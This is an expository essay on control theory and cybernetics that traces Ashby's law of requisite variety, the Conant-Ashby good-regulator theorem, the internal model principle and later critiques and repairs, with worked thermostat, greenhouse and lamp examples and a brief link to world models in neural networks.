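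Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam illustrate this with two people who can each move small objects but cannot cooperate to move a couch. Suppose each person pulls left or right with equal probability. Variety at scale 1 is the total information needed to describe both people's actions, and variety at scale 2 is the information those actions share.

| | Scale 1 | Scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two people acting independently | 2 bits | 0 bits |
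| Two people always pulling the same way | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Needed to move two separate boxes | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Needed to move one couch | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Ashby's original law doesn't explain why the independent pair fails with the couch, since the pair has 2 bits of variety and the couch requires only 1. The problem appears when the pair's variety is compared with the couch's requirement at scale 2. The coordinated pair can move the couch but not two boxes that have to go in different directions.

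Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam prove that this comparison holds generally. For a group to match its environment, each member must respond differently to every difference that matters for its part of the task, so one can tell from the member's action what that part required. If two parts of the task have something in common, the two members' actions must therefore have at least as much in common. The proof applies to any division of the group into parts, as long as the environment is divided in the same way. Like Ashby's law, it can be used to show that a group will fail, but not that it will succeed.

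In both pairs the two scales add up to 2 bits. This is an example of a general tradeoff, in which coordination increases variety at large scales by reducing it at small ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022) describe a hierarchy of seven people who would each have 3 units of variety on their own. If everyone copies the leader, the group has only 3 units, but all seven people carry out each choice. If the leader gives subordinates some freedom, the group can do more things at once, but with fewer people doing each one.

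Not every small disturbance needs a response. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) gives the example of raindrops, which a solid surface deflects without responding to each one. Other small disturbances need individual attention. Norman and Bar-Yam (2016), in *Special Operations Forces*, contrast the muscles, which move together to catch a ball, with the immune system, whose cells act largely on their own against microbes. They argue that a hierarchy suits large-scale tasks but fails at fine-grained ones, because reports lose locally important details as they pass upwards, and orders from the top cannot take account of them.

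Bar-Yam concluded that central control is inadequate for many problems in health care, education and the military. The mathematics supports this only where local conditions require different responses, which someone has to show case by case. It can also count against local control. In one of Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam's examples, a national education policy fails towns with different needs, but letting each city set its own international trade policy also fails. Overseeing a widely used AI model involves both kinds of task. Reviewers can judge separate conversations independently, but if a fault affects every copy of the model, somebody must be able to correct or withdraw all the copies together.

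## 1970–1976: the good-regulator theorem and the internal model principle

Ashby's law sets a minimum for how many responses a regulator needs, but it doesn't specify how much the regulator must know about the system it regulates. That question matters to anyone overseeing a system they don't fully understand. Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a sweeping answer, now known as the good-regulator theorem, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Five years later, control theorists proved the internal model principle, which sounds similar but rests on different assumptions and concerns a different kind of model.

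### What Conant and Ashby wanted to prove

By 1970 people were modelling the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banks. Roger Conant, an engineer at the University of Illinois, and Ashby noted that everyone regarded such models as optional, so a sponsor could always object that another method was better and the model was a waste of time. If regulation required a model, designers could start with one without worrying about this objection. Brain researchers would also benefit, since many people had suggested that the brain models its surroundings, but only as a possibility.

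One of Conant and Ashby's examples of regulation is a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances include the bird's angle of flight, the wind and the light, and the regulator is whatever happens in the hunter's brain. Regulation succeeds if the shot hits the bird despite the disturbances. For the theorem, however, they called a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. This measure works even for outcomes that people can only classify, such as the species of fish in a net, but it also makes a hunter who always misses in exactly the same way optimal.

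"Model" was much harder to define. A table-top replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model, and arguably so is a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, or a subway map on which only the connections are right. Conant and Ashby found no natural point at which such things stop being models. They admitted that adjusting the definitions might seem to let one prove almost anything, including the claim in their title. They settled on a weak definition, under which the regulator models the system if its responses are a function of the system's states.

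### The theorem and an example

The theorem involves three quantities. The state of the system, S, is random, with fixed probabilities. The regulator sees S and makes a response, R, which may itself be partly random. Together S and R determine the outcome, Z. A regulator is good if it meets two conditions: the entropy of Z is as low as possible, and R contains no needless randomness. The theorem is that for any such regulator there is a function h with

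R = h(S)

In other words, the regulator always responds in the same way to the same state.

Suppose the weather is equally likely to be cold, mild or hot, and a regulator with an outdoor thermometer chooses among four responses. The entries, invented for illustration, give the resulting room temperature in °C.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open windows | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
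| Mild | 24 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Hot | 28 | 24 | 28 | 20 |

Suppose the regulator heats the room in cold weather, cools it in hot weather, and in mild weather tosses a coin to decide between heating and doing nothing. The room is then at 20°C on every cold or hot day and on half the mild ones, a probability of 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 5/6. It is at 24°C with the remaining probability of 1/6. The entropy is

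−(5/6) log₂(5/6) − (1/6) log₂(1/6) ≈ 0.65 bits

If the regulator stops tossing the coin and does nothing on mild days, the room is always at 20°C and the entropy is zero.

### The proof

The proof relies on the fact that entropy falls when two probabilities become more unequal while their sum stays fixed. Two outcomes with probabilities p and q contribute −p log₂ p − q log₂ q to the entropy. If p rises slightly and q falls by the same amount, this contribution changes at the rate log₂(q/p), which is negative whenever p is greater than q. The terms for all other outcomes stay the same, so moving probability from the less likely outcome to the more likely one lowers the entropy. If p and q are equal, a move in either direction lowers it. In the example, 20°C is already the more likely outcome. If the regulator heats on a quarter of mild days instead of half, the probabilities become 11/12 and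 1/12, and the entropy falls from 0.65 to 0.41 bits.

Conant and Ashby derive from this the lemma that an optimal regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose one did. Both responses have nonzero probability, so a designer could shift a little probability from one to the other, in whichever direction makes the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. This would lower the entropy, so the regulator can't have been optimal. The argument holds for any probability distribution over the states.

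The lemma still allows some randomness. On a mild day, doing nothing and opening the windows both leave the room at 20°C, so a regulator that tosses a coin between them still keeps the entropy at zero. The second condition excludes this. The designer can pick either response and always use it in mild weather without changing the outcome. Doing the same for every state gives each state exactly one response, and this mapping from states to responses is the function h. In the example two regulators qualify, one that does nothing on mild days and one that opens the windows.

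Harwood (2024) concludes in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* that the theorem is a neat result about entropy but reveals little about models on its own. Later critics developed that objection, and others tried to repair the theorem.

### The qualifications and the brain

Conant and Ashby noted that a regulator that randomises harmlessly can be just as successful as the simplest one, so the "every" in their title covers only optimal regulators that are also as simple as possible. The probabilities of the system's states must also stay constant or change slowly, and if they change, the model has to change with them. How strongly the regulator resembles the system depends on how the two are connected. If both respond to the same disturbance, they considered the regulator a model in a stronger sense, because corresponding inputs produce corresponding behaviour. If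 the regulator receives information about the disturbance only through the system, its responses are just the system's states mapped by the function h.

The paper's abstract goes further than the theorem in requiring the regulator to be isomorphic with the system, which normally means that their structures match one to one. But h can give many states the same response. For example, the cooler in the previous section removed 2 degrees whether sunshine, visitors or cooking had made the room 2 degrees too warm, so nobody could work out the cause from its response.

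Conant and Ashby thought the theory of regulation would let scientists judge how efficiently the brain works, just as an understanding of pumps lets engineers judge the heart. In their boldest conclusion, they wrote that there could no longer be any question "about whether the brain models its environment: it must". Their abstract is more careful and applies this claim only so far as the brain is a successful and efficient regulator for survival. The proof requires a regulator that is strictly optimal and has no needless randomness, and they gave no evidence that any brain meets either condition.

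The paper has nevertheless been influential. Harwood counted more than 1,700 citations, and the Santa Fe Institute reprinted it among the founding papers of complexity science, with an introduction by the physicist James Crutchfield. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* treats today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

### Error control and cause control

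The 1970 paper also ranks the two ways a regulator can get its information, error control (feedback) and cause control (feedforward). The distinction comes from Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*.

A cow uses both kinds of control to keep its blood at a steady temperature. If the blood cools, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. This is error control, which can begin only after the blood has cooled. But when an experimenter puts a sensitive thermometer in a cow's brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, the temperature there rises without falling first. Nerves in the skin sense the cold air and the body starts to produce heat before the blood cools, so the error-controlled reflex is only a reserve.

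Conant and Ashby called error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation". They relied on Ashby's 1956 argument that feedback can never be perfect, which here means that it can't reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero, whereas cause control can, at least in principle. They believed that higher organisms evolve towards cause control, and the rest of their paper is mainly about regulators of that kind.

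In practice, cause control requires much more knowledge. Richard Kennaway, commenting on Harwood's explanation, pointed out that a heating system with no indoor thermometer would have to account for even the warmth that people and pets in the room give off. He also argued that the theorem doesn't cover an ordinary thermostat, because a thermostat senses the outcome, Z, and then changes it, while the theorem's diagram has no such loop. Harwood replied that one can treat each moment as a separate step, with the temperature at one step affecting the controller at the next. This removes the loop, but, as Kennaway noted, the thermostat still responds to earlier outcomes rather than to S.

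Conant's 1969 paper had already identified constraint in the sequence of disturbances as something an error-controlled regulator can exploit. If disturbances follow a pattern, past errors are evidence about the next disturbance. The internal model principle makes this idea exact for the case where the regulator completely removes the error in the long run.

### How a controller can cancel a steady disturbance

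Suppose a draught cools a room by 2 degrees at every step. If e(t) is how many degrees too cold the room is at step t, and h(t) is how many degrees of warmth the heater adds, then

e(t+1) = e(t) + 2 − h(t)

A proportional controller sets the heat to k times the current error, so it heats only when the room is too cold. The temperature stops changing only when the heater replaces the 2 degrees the room loses each step, which requires an error of 2/k. The room therefore stays 4 degrees too cold if k is 0.5, and 2 degrees too cold if k is 1.

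A larger k leaves a smaller error, but delay limits how large k can be. If the thermometer reading is one step old, the loop is stable only when k is below 1, so the remaining error is always more than 2 degrees. If the reading is ten steps old, the remaining error is more than 13 degrees.

The alternative is to give the controller a memory. Let it set the heat to the current error plus a quarter of the sum of all earlier errors:

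h(t) = e(t) + ¼·(e(0) + e(1) + … + e(t−1))

The table shows what happens if the room starts at its set point when the draught begins.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, proportional, k = 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.88 | 3.94 | 3.97 | 3.98 |
| Error, proportional, k = 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Error, with the sum | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
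| Heat due to the sum | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.38 | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.88 | 1.93 |

When the controller acts on the sum of past errors, the error shrinks towards zero. The sum stops changing only when the error is zero, and by then the heating it produces must replace the full 2 degrees that the draught removes. Engineers call this integral control, and the part that keeps the sum is an integrator.

The controller achieves this without a measurement of the draught or an accurate figure for the heater's power. Suppose the heater is worn and delivers only 80% of the heat ordered. The heat ordered by the sum then rises to 2.5 degrees instead of 2, and the error still goes to zero. A cause-controlled regulator that measured the draught perfectly and ordered exactly 2 degrees of heat would get only 1.6. The room would lose another 0.4 degrees at every step and be 4 degrees too cold after ten. Conant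 and Ashby were right that the error-controlled room has to get cold first, but "demonstrably inferior" is too strong a description of feedback when the disturbance is steady and the regulator's knowledge of the plant is imperfect.

### The internal model principle

When the error is zero, the integrator's next value equals its present one. The same is true of a constant draught. The integrator is a model of the draught in the sense that it can generate the same signal by itself.

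A single integrator can't remove the error caused by every disturbance. If the draught gets stronger by 0.1 degrees at every step, the sum must also grow by 0.1 degrees per step. It grows by a quarter of the error each time, so the room stays 0.4 degrees too cold. To remove that error, the controller needs a second integrator that sums the output of the first. For a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular cycle, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period.

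Engineers had long known that adding an internal model to a feedback controller works. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, dates the mathematical basis to work done at Bell Telephone Laboratories by the 1930s. That work implied that feedback alone reduces the final error only by correcting very strongly, and that adding an internal model removes the error with moderate correction. Work in the 1970s proved that the model is necessary.

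Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved this for linear systems, where the effects of separate inputs add up. They considered controllers that stay stable and keep removing the error when certain properties of the system change slightly, as when the heater wears. They showed that any such controller must use feedback of the quantity it regulates. The loop must also contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances, and of the process that generates any changing set point the system has to follow.

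*Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) extended the result to abstract machines that move from one state to another. Wonham's 2018 version has a short proof, which goes roughly as follows. Let w be the state of the outside world that produces the disturbance, and let f(w) be its next state.

Wonham assumes that the whole system eventually settles into a pattern determined by the outside world, with no error. The controller's state is then some function g(w). He also assumes error feedback, which means that the controller receives no outside influence while the error is zero. Its next state therefore depends only on its present one, by some rule a. When the world moves from w to f(w), the controller has to move from g(w) to g(f(w)), so

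a(g(w)) = g(f(w))

The last assumption is that someone watching the controller's successive states could tell any two states of the outside world apart. Each controller state determines all the later ones, so the first must be enough to tell them apart. Therefore g never gives two states of the world the same controller state, and the rule a is a faithful copy of f. For example, if a room repeatedly gains 2 degrees at one step and loses 2 at the next, a controller that cancels this exactly has to keep alternating between cooling and heating, even though its thermometer always reads 20°C.

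A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, an explanation on LessWrong, objected that the theorem seems to assume its conclusion. The post's author largely agreed, but said the interesting claim is that the theorem's assumptions hold naturally for real controllers that work. The last assumption comes close to stipulating that the controller tracks the outside world. Wonham notes that without this assumption, the controller copies only the part of the world it can detect. The proof adds that the controller must do the tracking by itself, since no error reaches it.

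Some such condition is necessary because, as Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, a system whose output is zero for every input contains no model of anything. A perfectly insulated room, for example, stays at the same temperature without a model of the weather. Francis and Wonham ruled out such cases by requiring the controller to keep working when the plant changes. Sontag instead requires the output to react to sudden changes in the input before returning to normal, and he does not need to divide the system into a plant and a controller. He describes the principle as a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions.

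Sontag's version is intended for biology, where the boundary between plant and controller is often unclear. The bacterium *E. coli* senses chemicals around it through receptors. When the concentration of a chemical rises and stays high, the receptors' activity changes and then returns to its usual level. In the model he examines, the total quantity of receptors changes at a rate equal to the difference between the current activity and the usual level. The total is therefore a running sum of past errors, like the sum in the heating controller.

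Integral control is also the principle's greatest success in engineering. *Regulation without calibration* (Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the reason most industrial controllers exist. An integrator needs no calibration, because the same rule works for a constant disturbance of any size. Other signals are much harder to handle. An oscillator used to model a periodic signal has to match the real cycle exactly, and in a changing environment there may be no fixed value to match. A controller can adjust its model as it runs, but Sepulchre and colleagues argue that such adaptation has historically made controllers less robust. They propose regulating only the timing of particular events, such as when a pendulum passes its lowest point, but acknowledge that no theory of this exists yet.

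### How the assumptions differ

In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) regard the principle as in some sense a formal version of the cybernetic slogan about good regulators. The two theorems start from different assumptions, however.

| | Good-regulator theorem | Internal model principle |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator responds to | The state of the system | The error |
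| What counts as success | The lowest possible entropy of outcomes | An error that goes to zero |
| What produces the disturbances | Chance, with fixed probabilities | A process that follows a fixed rule |
| Further condition | No needless randomness | Success despite small changes in the plant, or a similar requirement |
| What the regulator must have | One response for each state | A copy of the process that produces the disturbances |

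The 1970 proof does not involve time. The function h is a fixed list of responses, so a regulator that follows it needs no memory. The integrator consists entirely of memory, so its response to the same error can change over time. In the heating table, the error is 2 degrees at both step 1 and step 2, but the controller's output is 2 degrees of heat at step 1 and 2.5 at step 2, because the error has lasted longer.

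The two results also differ in what is modelled. For Conant and Ashby, the regulator models the system it regulates. In the internal model principle, the controller models the source of the disturbances and can contain very little information about the plant. The designer of the heating controller needs to know enough about the room to choose correction strengths that keep the loop stable, but the controller itself contains no description of the walls or the heater. Its model of the outside world is also limited. Baltieri and colleagues note that Wonham called the environment in his theory a "convenient fiction", which stands for whatever disturbances the designer wants the controller to cancel. An integrator models only the constancy of a disturbance, whether the cause is a draught or a cold wall.

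Both theorems also set a very high standard of success. The good-regulator theorem requires the lowest possible entropy, and the internal model principle requires the error to vanish. Neither theorem covers a regulator that falls slightly short of its standard, however useful. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that can only switch the heating on or off. It has no integrator, so the temperature keeps swinging a little above and below the set point, which is good enough for most homes.

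## 2016–2025: what the good-regulator theorem fails to show, and attempts to repair it

Researchers cited the good-regulator theorem for decades without much discussion of what it proves. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that treat the theorem as proof that a brain or a robot needs an internal model. In one of these works, the model is meant to be rich enough to simulate possible futures.

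In 2016 the mathematician John Baez tried to work through the 1970 paper for a blog post and got stuck, because the paper uses notation in unusual ways and does not clearly state its hypotheses or conclusion. He instead stated his own version, based on a guess at what Conant and Ashby had meant. John Wentworth (2021) wrote in a LessWrong post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, that the 1970 paper's title and summary might be the most misleading he had ever seen in mathematics, and he offered a repair.

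### A rule for acting is not a model

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as a model if its response is a function of the system's state, and a constant response meets that condition. If it is always 20°C outside, a regulator can hold the room at 20°C by keeping the windows open. This regulator is optimal and deterministic, so by their definition it is a model of the room, though nobody could learn anything about the room by watching it. Harwood does not think it makes sense to call such a regulator a model. Thobani's example is a golf green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every putt goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator there and, by the definition, a model of where the hole is.

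Wentworth pointed out that a regulator that merely repeats its input would count as a model under the theorem. The 1970 proof assumes that the regulator observes the system's state directly, so the regulator never has to infer it.

Erdogan (2021), in *On Conant and Ashby's "Good Regulator Theorem"*, explains the confusion in terms of reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state and a model predicts what each action would lead to. The theorem is about policies. In the earlier heating example, the policy has three entries: heat in cold weather, do nothing in mild weather and cool in hot weather. The model is the whole table of twelve temperatures. A regulator that contains only the policy cannot predict what would happen if it opened the windows on a cold day. AI researchers call a method "model-free" if it learns a policy without learning such a table, but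 Erdogan notes that even these methods are model-based by Conant and Ashby's definition.

This objection is correct, and it is enough to refute the paper's title as most readers understand it. There is also practical evidence against the title. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

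### Predictable outcomes can be bad ones

Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a long introduction to the theorem. A thermostat that reliably brings a room to 350°F (about 177°C) counts as a good regulator, like the hunter who always misses in the same way.

TurnTrout, a commenter on Wentworth's post, imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Suppose a regulator tries to clean them every day, but chance events defeat it one day in ten. The outcome then has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. A regulator that does nothing leaves the streets full of rubbish every day, so its outcome has an entropy of zero. The theorem therefore applies to the idle regulator and not to the one that cleans.

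Conant and Ashby listed several ways to measure success and said they were using entropy. Harwood (2025), in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, defends this choice by arguing that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though never sufficient. A thermostat could average 25°C while letting the temperature range evenly from −25°C to 75°C, but a better one keeps it in a narrow band. Low entropy is not always necessary, since in TurnTrout's city the better outcome has the higher entropy.

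Wentworth replied that one can turn any problem of maximising utility (a numerical score for how good an outcome is) into a problem of minimising entropy. One first subtracts a constant from all the utilities so that none is above zero. Then, for an outcome with a utility of −3, one tosses a fair coin three times and counts the list of results as part of the outcome. Worse outcomes bring more tosses and so more entropy.

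As stated, this doesn't quite work, because minimising entropy can select a worse policy. Suppose one policy always gives a utility of −1. It leads to one toss, so the entropy is 1 bit. Another policy gives 0 half the time and −1 the other half, which is better on average. But its list of tosses is empty with probability 1/2, heads with probability 1/4 and tails with probability 1/4, so its entropy is 1.5 bits.

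Another commenter explained that this happens because the total entropy includes the uncertainty about which utility will occur, as well as the uncertainty of the tosses. The commenter's exact correction makes the number of tosses depend on how probable each outcome is, which is awkward because the regulator's own choices change those probabilities. A cruder remedy is to multiply all the utilities by a large number first. With ten tosses in place of one, the first policy has an entropy of 10 bits and the second only 6. Wentworth's idea therefore holds approximately, but he accepted that the 1970 proof does not cover it. That proof requires the state and the response to determine the outcome, and coin tosses violate this condition.

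### A thermostat senses its own results

Richard Kennaway objected that a thermostat senses the outcome, not the disturbance, which led to a long argument in the comments on Harwood's 2024 explanation. Kennaway also rejected Harwood's proposal to unroll the loop into separate time steps, arguing that time is continuous for a real thermostat.

Another participant suggested that household heating is too easy a case, and that tighter control would require prediction. Kennaway pointed to a commercial device for precise temperature control that senses only temperature. Its corrections depend on the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate at which the error is changing, and there is no sign of a model in its manual. When someone proposed a robot that estimates its position from the turning of its wheels and never measures it, he replied that such a robot controls only its estimate, which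 drifts away from the true position if the wheels slip.

Unrolling puts feedback into a form that a theorem of this kind can handle, but the original theorem is not the right one, because its 1970 proof requires the regulator to have access to the full state. In a draughty room, the next temperature depends on the draught as well as on the present temperature and the heater, and the thermostat has no reading of the draught. Harwood later supplied the version needed for incomplete information.

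Even then, the theorem's standard of success is odd for an engineer. In the room that a draught cools by 2 degrees at every step, a controller that knew the heater's exact power could infer the draught from the first error and remove that error completely by step 2. The integral controller, which acts on the sum of past errors, was still 0.13 degrees off at step 8, so it is not optimal in the theorem's sense. Yet it is usually the better choice because it will still remove the error after the heater has worn.

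When Kennaway asked in 2025 for a practical example of something the theorem does cover, Harwood said the theorem was a toy model. He was interested in agent foundations, the study of what goal-directed systems must be like in general, not in building better thermostats.

### Thobani's springs and rocks

The internal model principle requires a faithful copy of the process that generates the disturbances, which rules out a constant response to a changing world. Thobani argues that even this definition of a model is too loose.

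One of Thobani's examples is a bicycle's suspension, in which the length of the spring corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the front wheel. He supposes that the ground gradually levels out, with each change in height half the one before, until it is flat and the frame is steady. He shows that the spring then meets all the principle's conditions. But nobody could use the spring to simulate the ground ahead, because its length at every moment depends on the ground already under the wheel.

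A defender might require that the outside world stop affecting the controller once the error is zero. Thobani answers with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Nothing moves the rock after that. The rock's pattern of radioactive emissions also acts as a kind of clock. A rock on the beach at an even-numbered time corresponds to a high wave, and so does a rock on the seabed at an odd-numbered time. The rock's state therefore always matches the current wave, though no wave touches it any longer. Thobani concludes that a matching pattern is easy to obtain, and that a real model must make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

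These examples count against the definition more than against the principle. The bicycle becomes steady only because the ground becomes level, which leaves no disturbance to cancel, and the rock regulates nothing. The heating controller does use its integrator, which sets the heat that replaces what the draught removes. But Thobani is right that people who cite the principle as evidence about minds usually want much more than this, such as the ability to simulate possible futures, which an integrator that has settled at 2 degrees of heat does not provide.

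### Regulators that see only part of the state

Wentworth's repair begins by giving the regulator evidence X instead of the state S. Suppose X is the sky and wind that a greenhouse controller observes in the evening, and S is whether there will be a frost that night. The sky is either clear or cloudy, the wind is either north or south, and all four combinations are equally likely. The chance of frost is 90% with a clear sky and a north wind, 10% with a cloudy sky and a south wind, and 50% with either of the other combinations.

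If the controller maximises expected utility, the two mixed cases pose the same problem, so the same responses are best in both. Wentworth concluded that an optimal regulator without needless variation responds only to the probabilities of S given X. It behaves as if it had calculated the chance of frost from the readings and then used only that.

He was unsure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy, because its decisions in different cases affect one another. If the greenhouse is always at 18°C after one reading and always at 22°C after another, the temperature has zero entropy after either reading, but 1 bit of entropy overall if the two readings are equally likely.

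Harwood proved in January 2025 that it does hold. Suppose that after a certain reading the regulator heats with probability q and otherwise does nothing. Compare it with two regulators that behave identically to it after every other reading, but after this reading one always heats and the other never does. The randomising regulator's distribution of outcomes is a mixture of theirs, in the proportions q and 1 − q. A mixture's entropy is at least the weighted average of its parts' entropies, and strictly greater if the parts differ. So at least one of the two consistent regulators achieves lower entropy than the randomising one, unless all three produce the same distribution, in which case the randomness is unnecessary.

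A similar argument applies to the two mixed evenings. Knowing which of them has occurred gives no more information about frost than a coin toss would, so a regulator that responds differently to them is in effect randomising.

Harwood's version also allows the outcome to be partly random once the state and the response are fixed, so it covers Wentworth's lists of coin tosses. The first objection still applies, because a constant response can qualify. Harwood stresses that the result is about a controller's behaviour, not its internal structure. A controller could satisfy it with a list of four readings and a response to each, without any estimate of the chance of frost.

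### Wentworth's repaired theorem

To draw a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth split its information into two parts. The first input, X, arrives, and the regulator keeps some of it in a memory, M. A second input, Y, later reveals which task the regulator faces. The regulator must then choose its response using only M and Y.

In the greenhouse, let Y be a message at midnight saying whether orchids or ferns are inside. Heating costs £30 for the night. A frost in an unheated greenhouse destroys £100 worth of orchids or £40 worth of ferns. Heating is therefore worthwhile for orchids if the chance of frost is above 30%, and for ferns if it is above 75%.

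| Evening | Chance of frost | If orchids | If ferns | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, north wind | 90% | Heat | Heat | A |
| Clear, south wind | 50% | Heat | Don't heat | B |
| Cloudy, north wind | 50% | Heat | Don't heat | B |
| Cloudy, south wind | 10% | Don't heat | Don't heat | C |

The controller has to store whether the evening was A, B or C. If it gave A and B the same label, it would have to treat them alike when ferns arrived, and would be wrong for one of them. It doesn't need to distinguish the two mixed evenings. Storing the full reading would take 2 bits on average, while the three labels take 1.5.

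The general proof has the same two halves. If two values of X give the same probabilities for S, the best response is the same for every task, so M does not distinguish them if it stores as little as possible. If they give different probabilities, and this changes the best response for some task, an optimal regulator must tell them apart when that task comes up, so M must differ. M therefore corresponds one to one with the probabilities of S given X.

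The result holds only if the controller faces a wide range of tasks. If the greenhouse only ever held orchids, the controller could decide in the evening and store only "heat" or "don't heat", which takes about 0.81 bits. If a fifth kind of evening had a 60% chance of frost, the controller could label it B, because the best decision for each plant is the same at 60% as at 50%. With a third plant worth £55, it would have to distinguish the 60% evenings from the 50% ones, since heating for that plant is worthwhile only above about 55%. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a reply to Wentworth, argues more generally that a regulator has to model only what affects its utility. This is why model-free learning can succeed.

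"Model" also still means less here than it might seem to. The memory holds the label A, which doesn't encode the 90% chance. If the true chance were 95%, the rest of the table would be the same. For this reason, *Natural Abstraction*, a 2023 post that extends the theorem, argues that the regulator as a whole encodes the probabilities, through its memory together with its strategy for using it. The controller also doesn't need to represent why a north wind brings frost. Wentworth called the theorem a side-project and said he was more interested in when a regulator's model mirrors the structure of its environment.

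### What neural networks share with the theorem

Training a neural network has a similar structure. The training data correspond to X. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, correspond to M because they hold whatever the network keeps from the data. A user's question, which arrives after training, corresponds to Y. Developers do not know which questions users will ask, so training has to prepare a language model for a far wider range of tasks than the greenhouse controller faces. One reader of Wentworth's post took it as a fairly rigorous argument that networks trained on complex, open-ended tasks will build and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth expected the theorem to apply to most kinds of network, though someone would first have to work out what counts as X, Y, M and S in each.

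The resemblance is weaker while a language model is reading. Most current models can look back at every earlier word when a question arrives, so they don't have to compress the text in advance.

Training also does not force a network to store as little as possible, but even without this condition, the theorem still shows that M contains at least the probabilities, perhaps along with much else. A greenhouse controller with spare memory could keep all four readings and act just as well, and its memory would still differ between any two evenings with different chances of frost.

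The requirement of perfect decisions is a bigger problem. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) dismisses the original theorem as having little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in real settings. Wentworth's version still assumes optimality. Suppose the greenhouse controller labels the 90% evenings B. It then makes mistakes only on those evenings, and only when ferns arrive. Each mistake costs £6 on average, raising the expected cost of a night with ferns from £18.50 to £20. A controller can therefore lose one of its three distinctions and still perform nearly as well as an optimal one, and Wentworth's theorem puts no limit on how much a nearly optimal regulator may leave out.

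## 2000–2026: newer theorems on when a capable agent must carry information about its world

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd had proved a bound two decades earlier that, unlike Wentworth's theorem, holds for any controller, good or bad. More recent theorems link an agent's success to richer kinds of knowledge, including how the world will respond to its actions.

### What one bit of information can buy

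Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared two kinds of controller. A blind controller acts without any information about the plant's state, like a timer that runs a heater for an hour every morning. A sighted controller takes a reading first. If X is the plant's state before the action and X′ its state afterwards, success is the fall in entropy, H(X) − H(X′). The controller's information about the plant is

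I(X;C) = H(X) + H(C) − H(X,C)

where C is the controller's own state and H(X,C) is the entropy of the pair. This quantity, called mutual information, is the number of bits by which knowing C reduces the uncertainty about X. The bound is

fall in entropy ≤ largest fall under blind control + I(X;C)

Their simplest example has a plant with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. Suppose the plant is a lamp that is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can press its switch. A controller that can't see the lamp achieves nothing, because the lamp is equally likely to end up on or off whether or not the controller presses the switch. A controller that can see the lamp has 1 bit of information. If it presses the switch only when the lamp is on, the lamp always ends up off, and the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero. If its sensor is right only nine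 times in ten, the controller has 0.53 bits of information. The same strategy then leaves the lamp off nine times in ten, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. In both cases, the entropy falls by as much as the bound allows.

The proof can start from an observation in Touchette and Lloyd's longer 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Once a sighted controller has taken its reading, it is like a blind controller facing a less uncertain plant. On average, the reading removes I(X;C) bits of uncertainty, and the action that follows can remove no more than the most that blind control can remove. Uncertainty about the outcome is at least as great without knowing the reading as with it, so the total reduction can't exceed the sum of these two amounts.

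Ashby's law fits into this bound. In his game, a blind cooler cannot reduce the entropy if no outcome repeats within a column, so any reduction must come from information. In the version where sunshine, visitors or cooking could warm the room, each outcome occurred three times in its column. A blind cooler there reduces the entropy by log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, which accounts for the correction term, log₂ k, that Ashby had to add. A thermometer reading that provides another 1.585 bits removes the rest.

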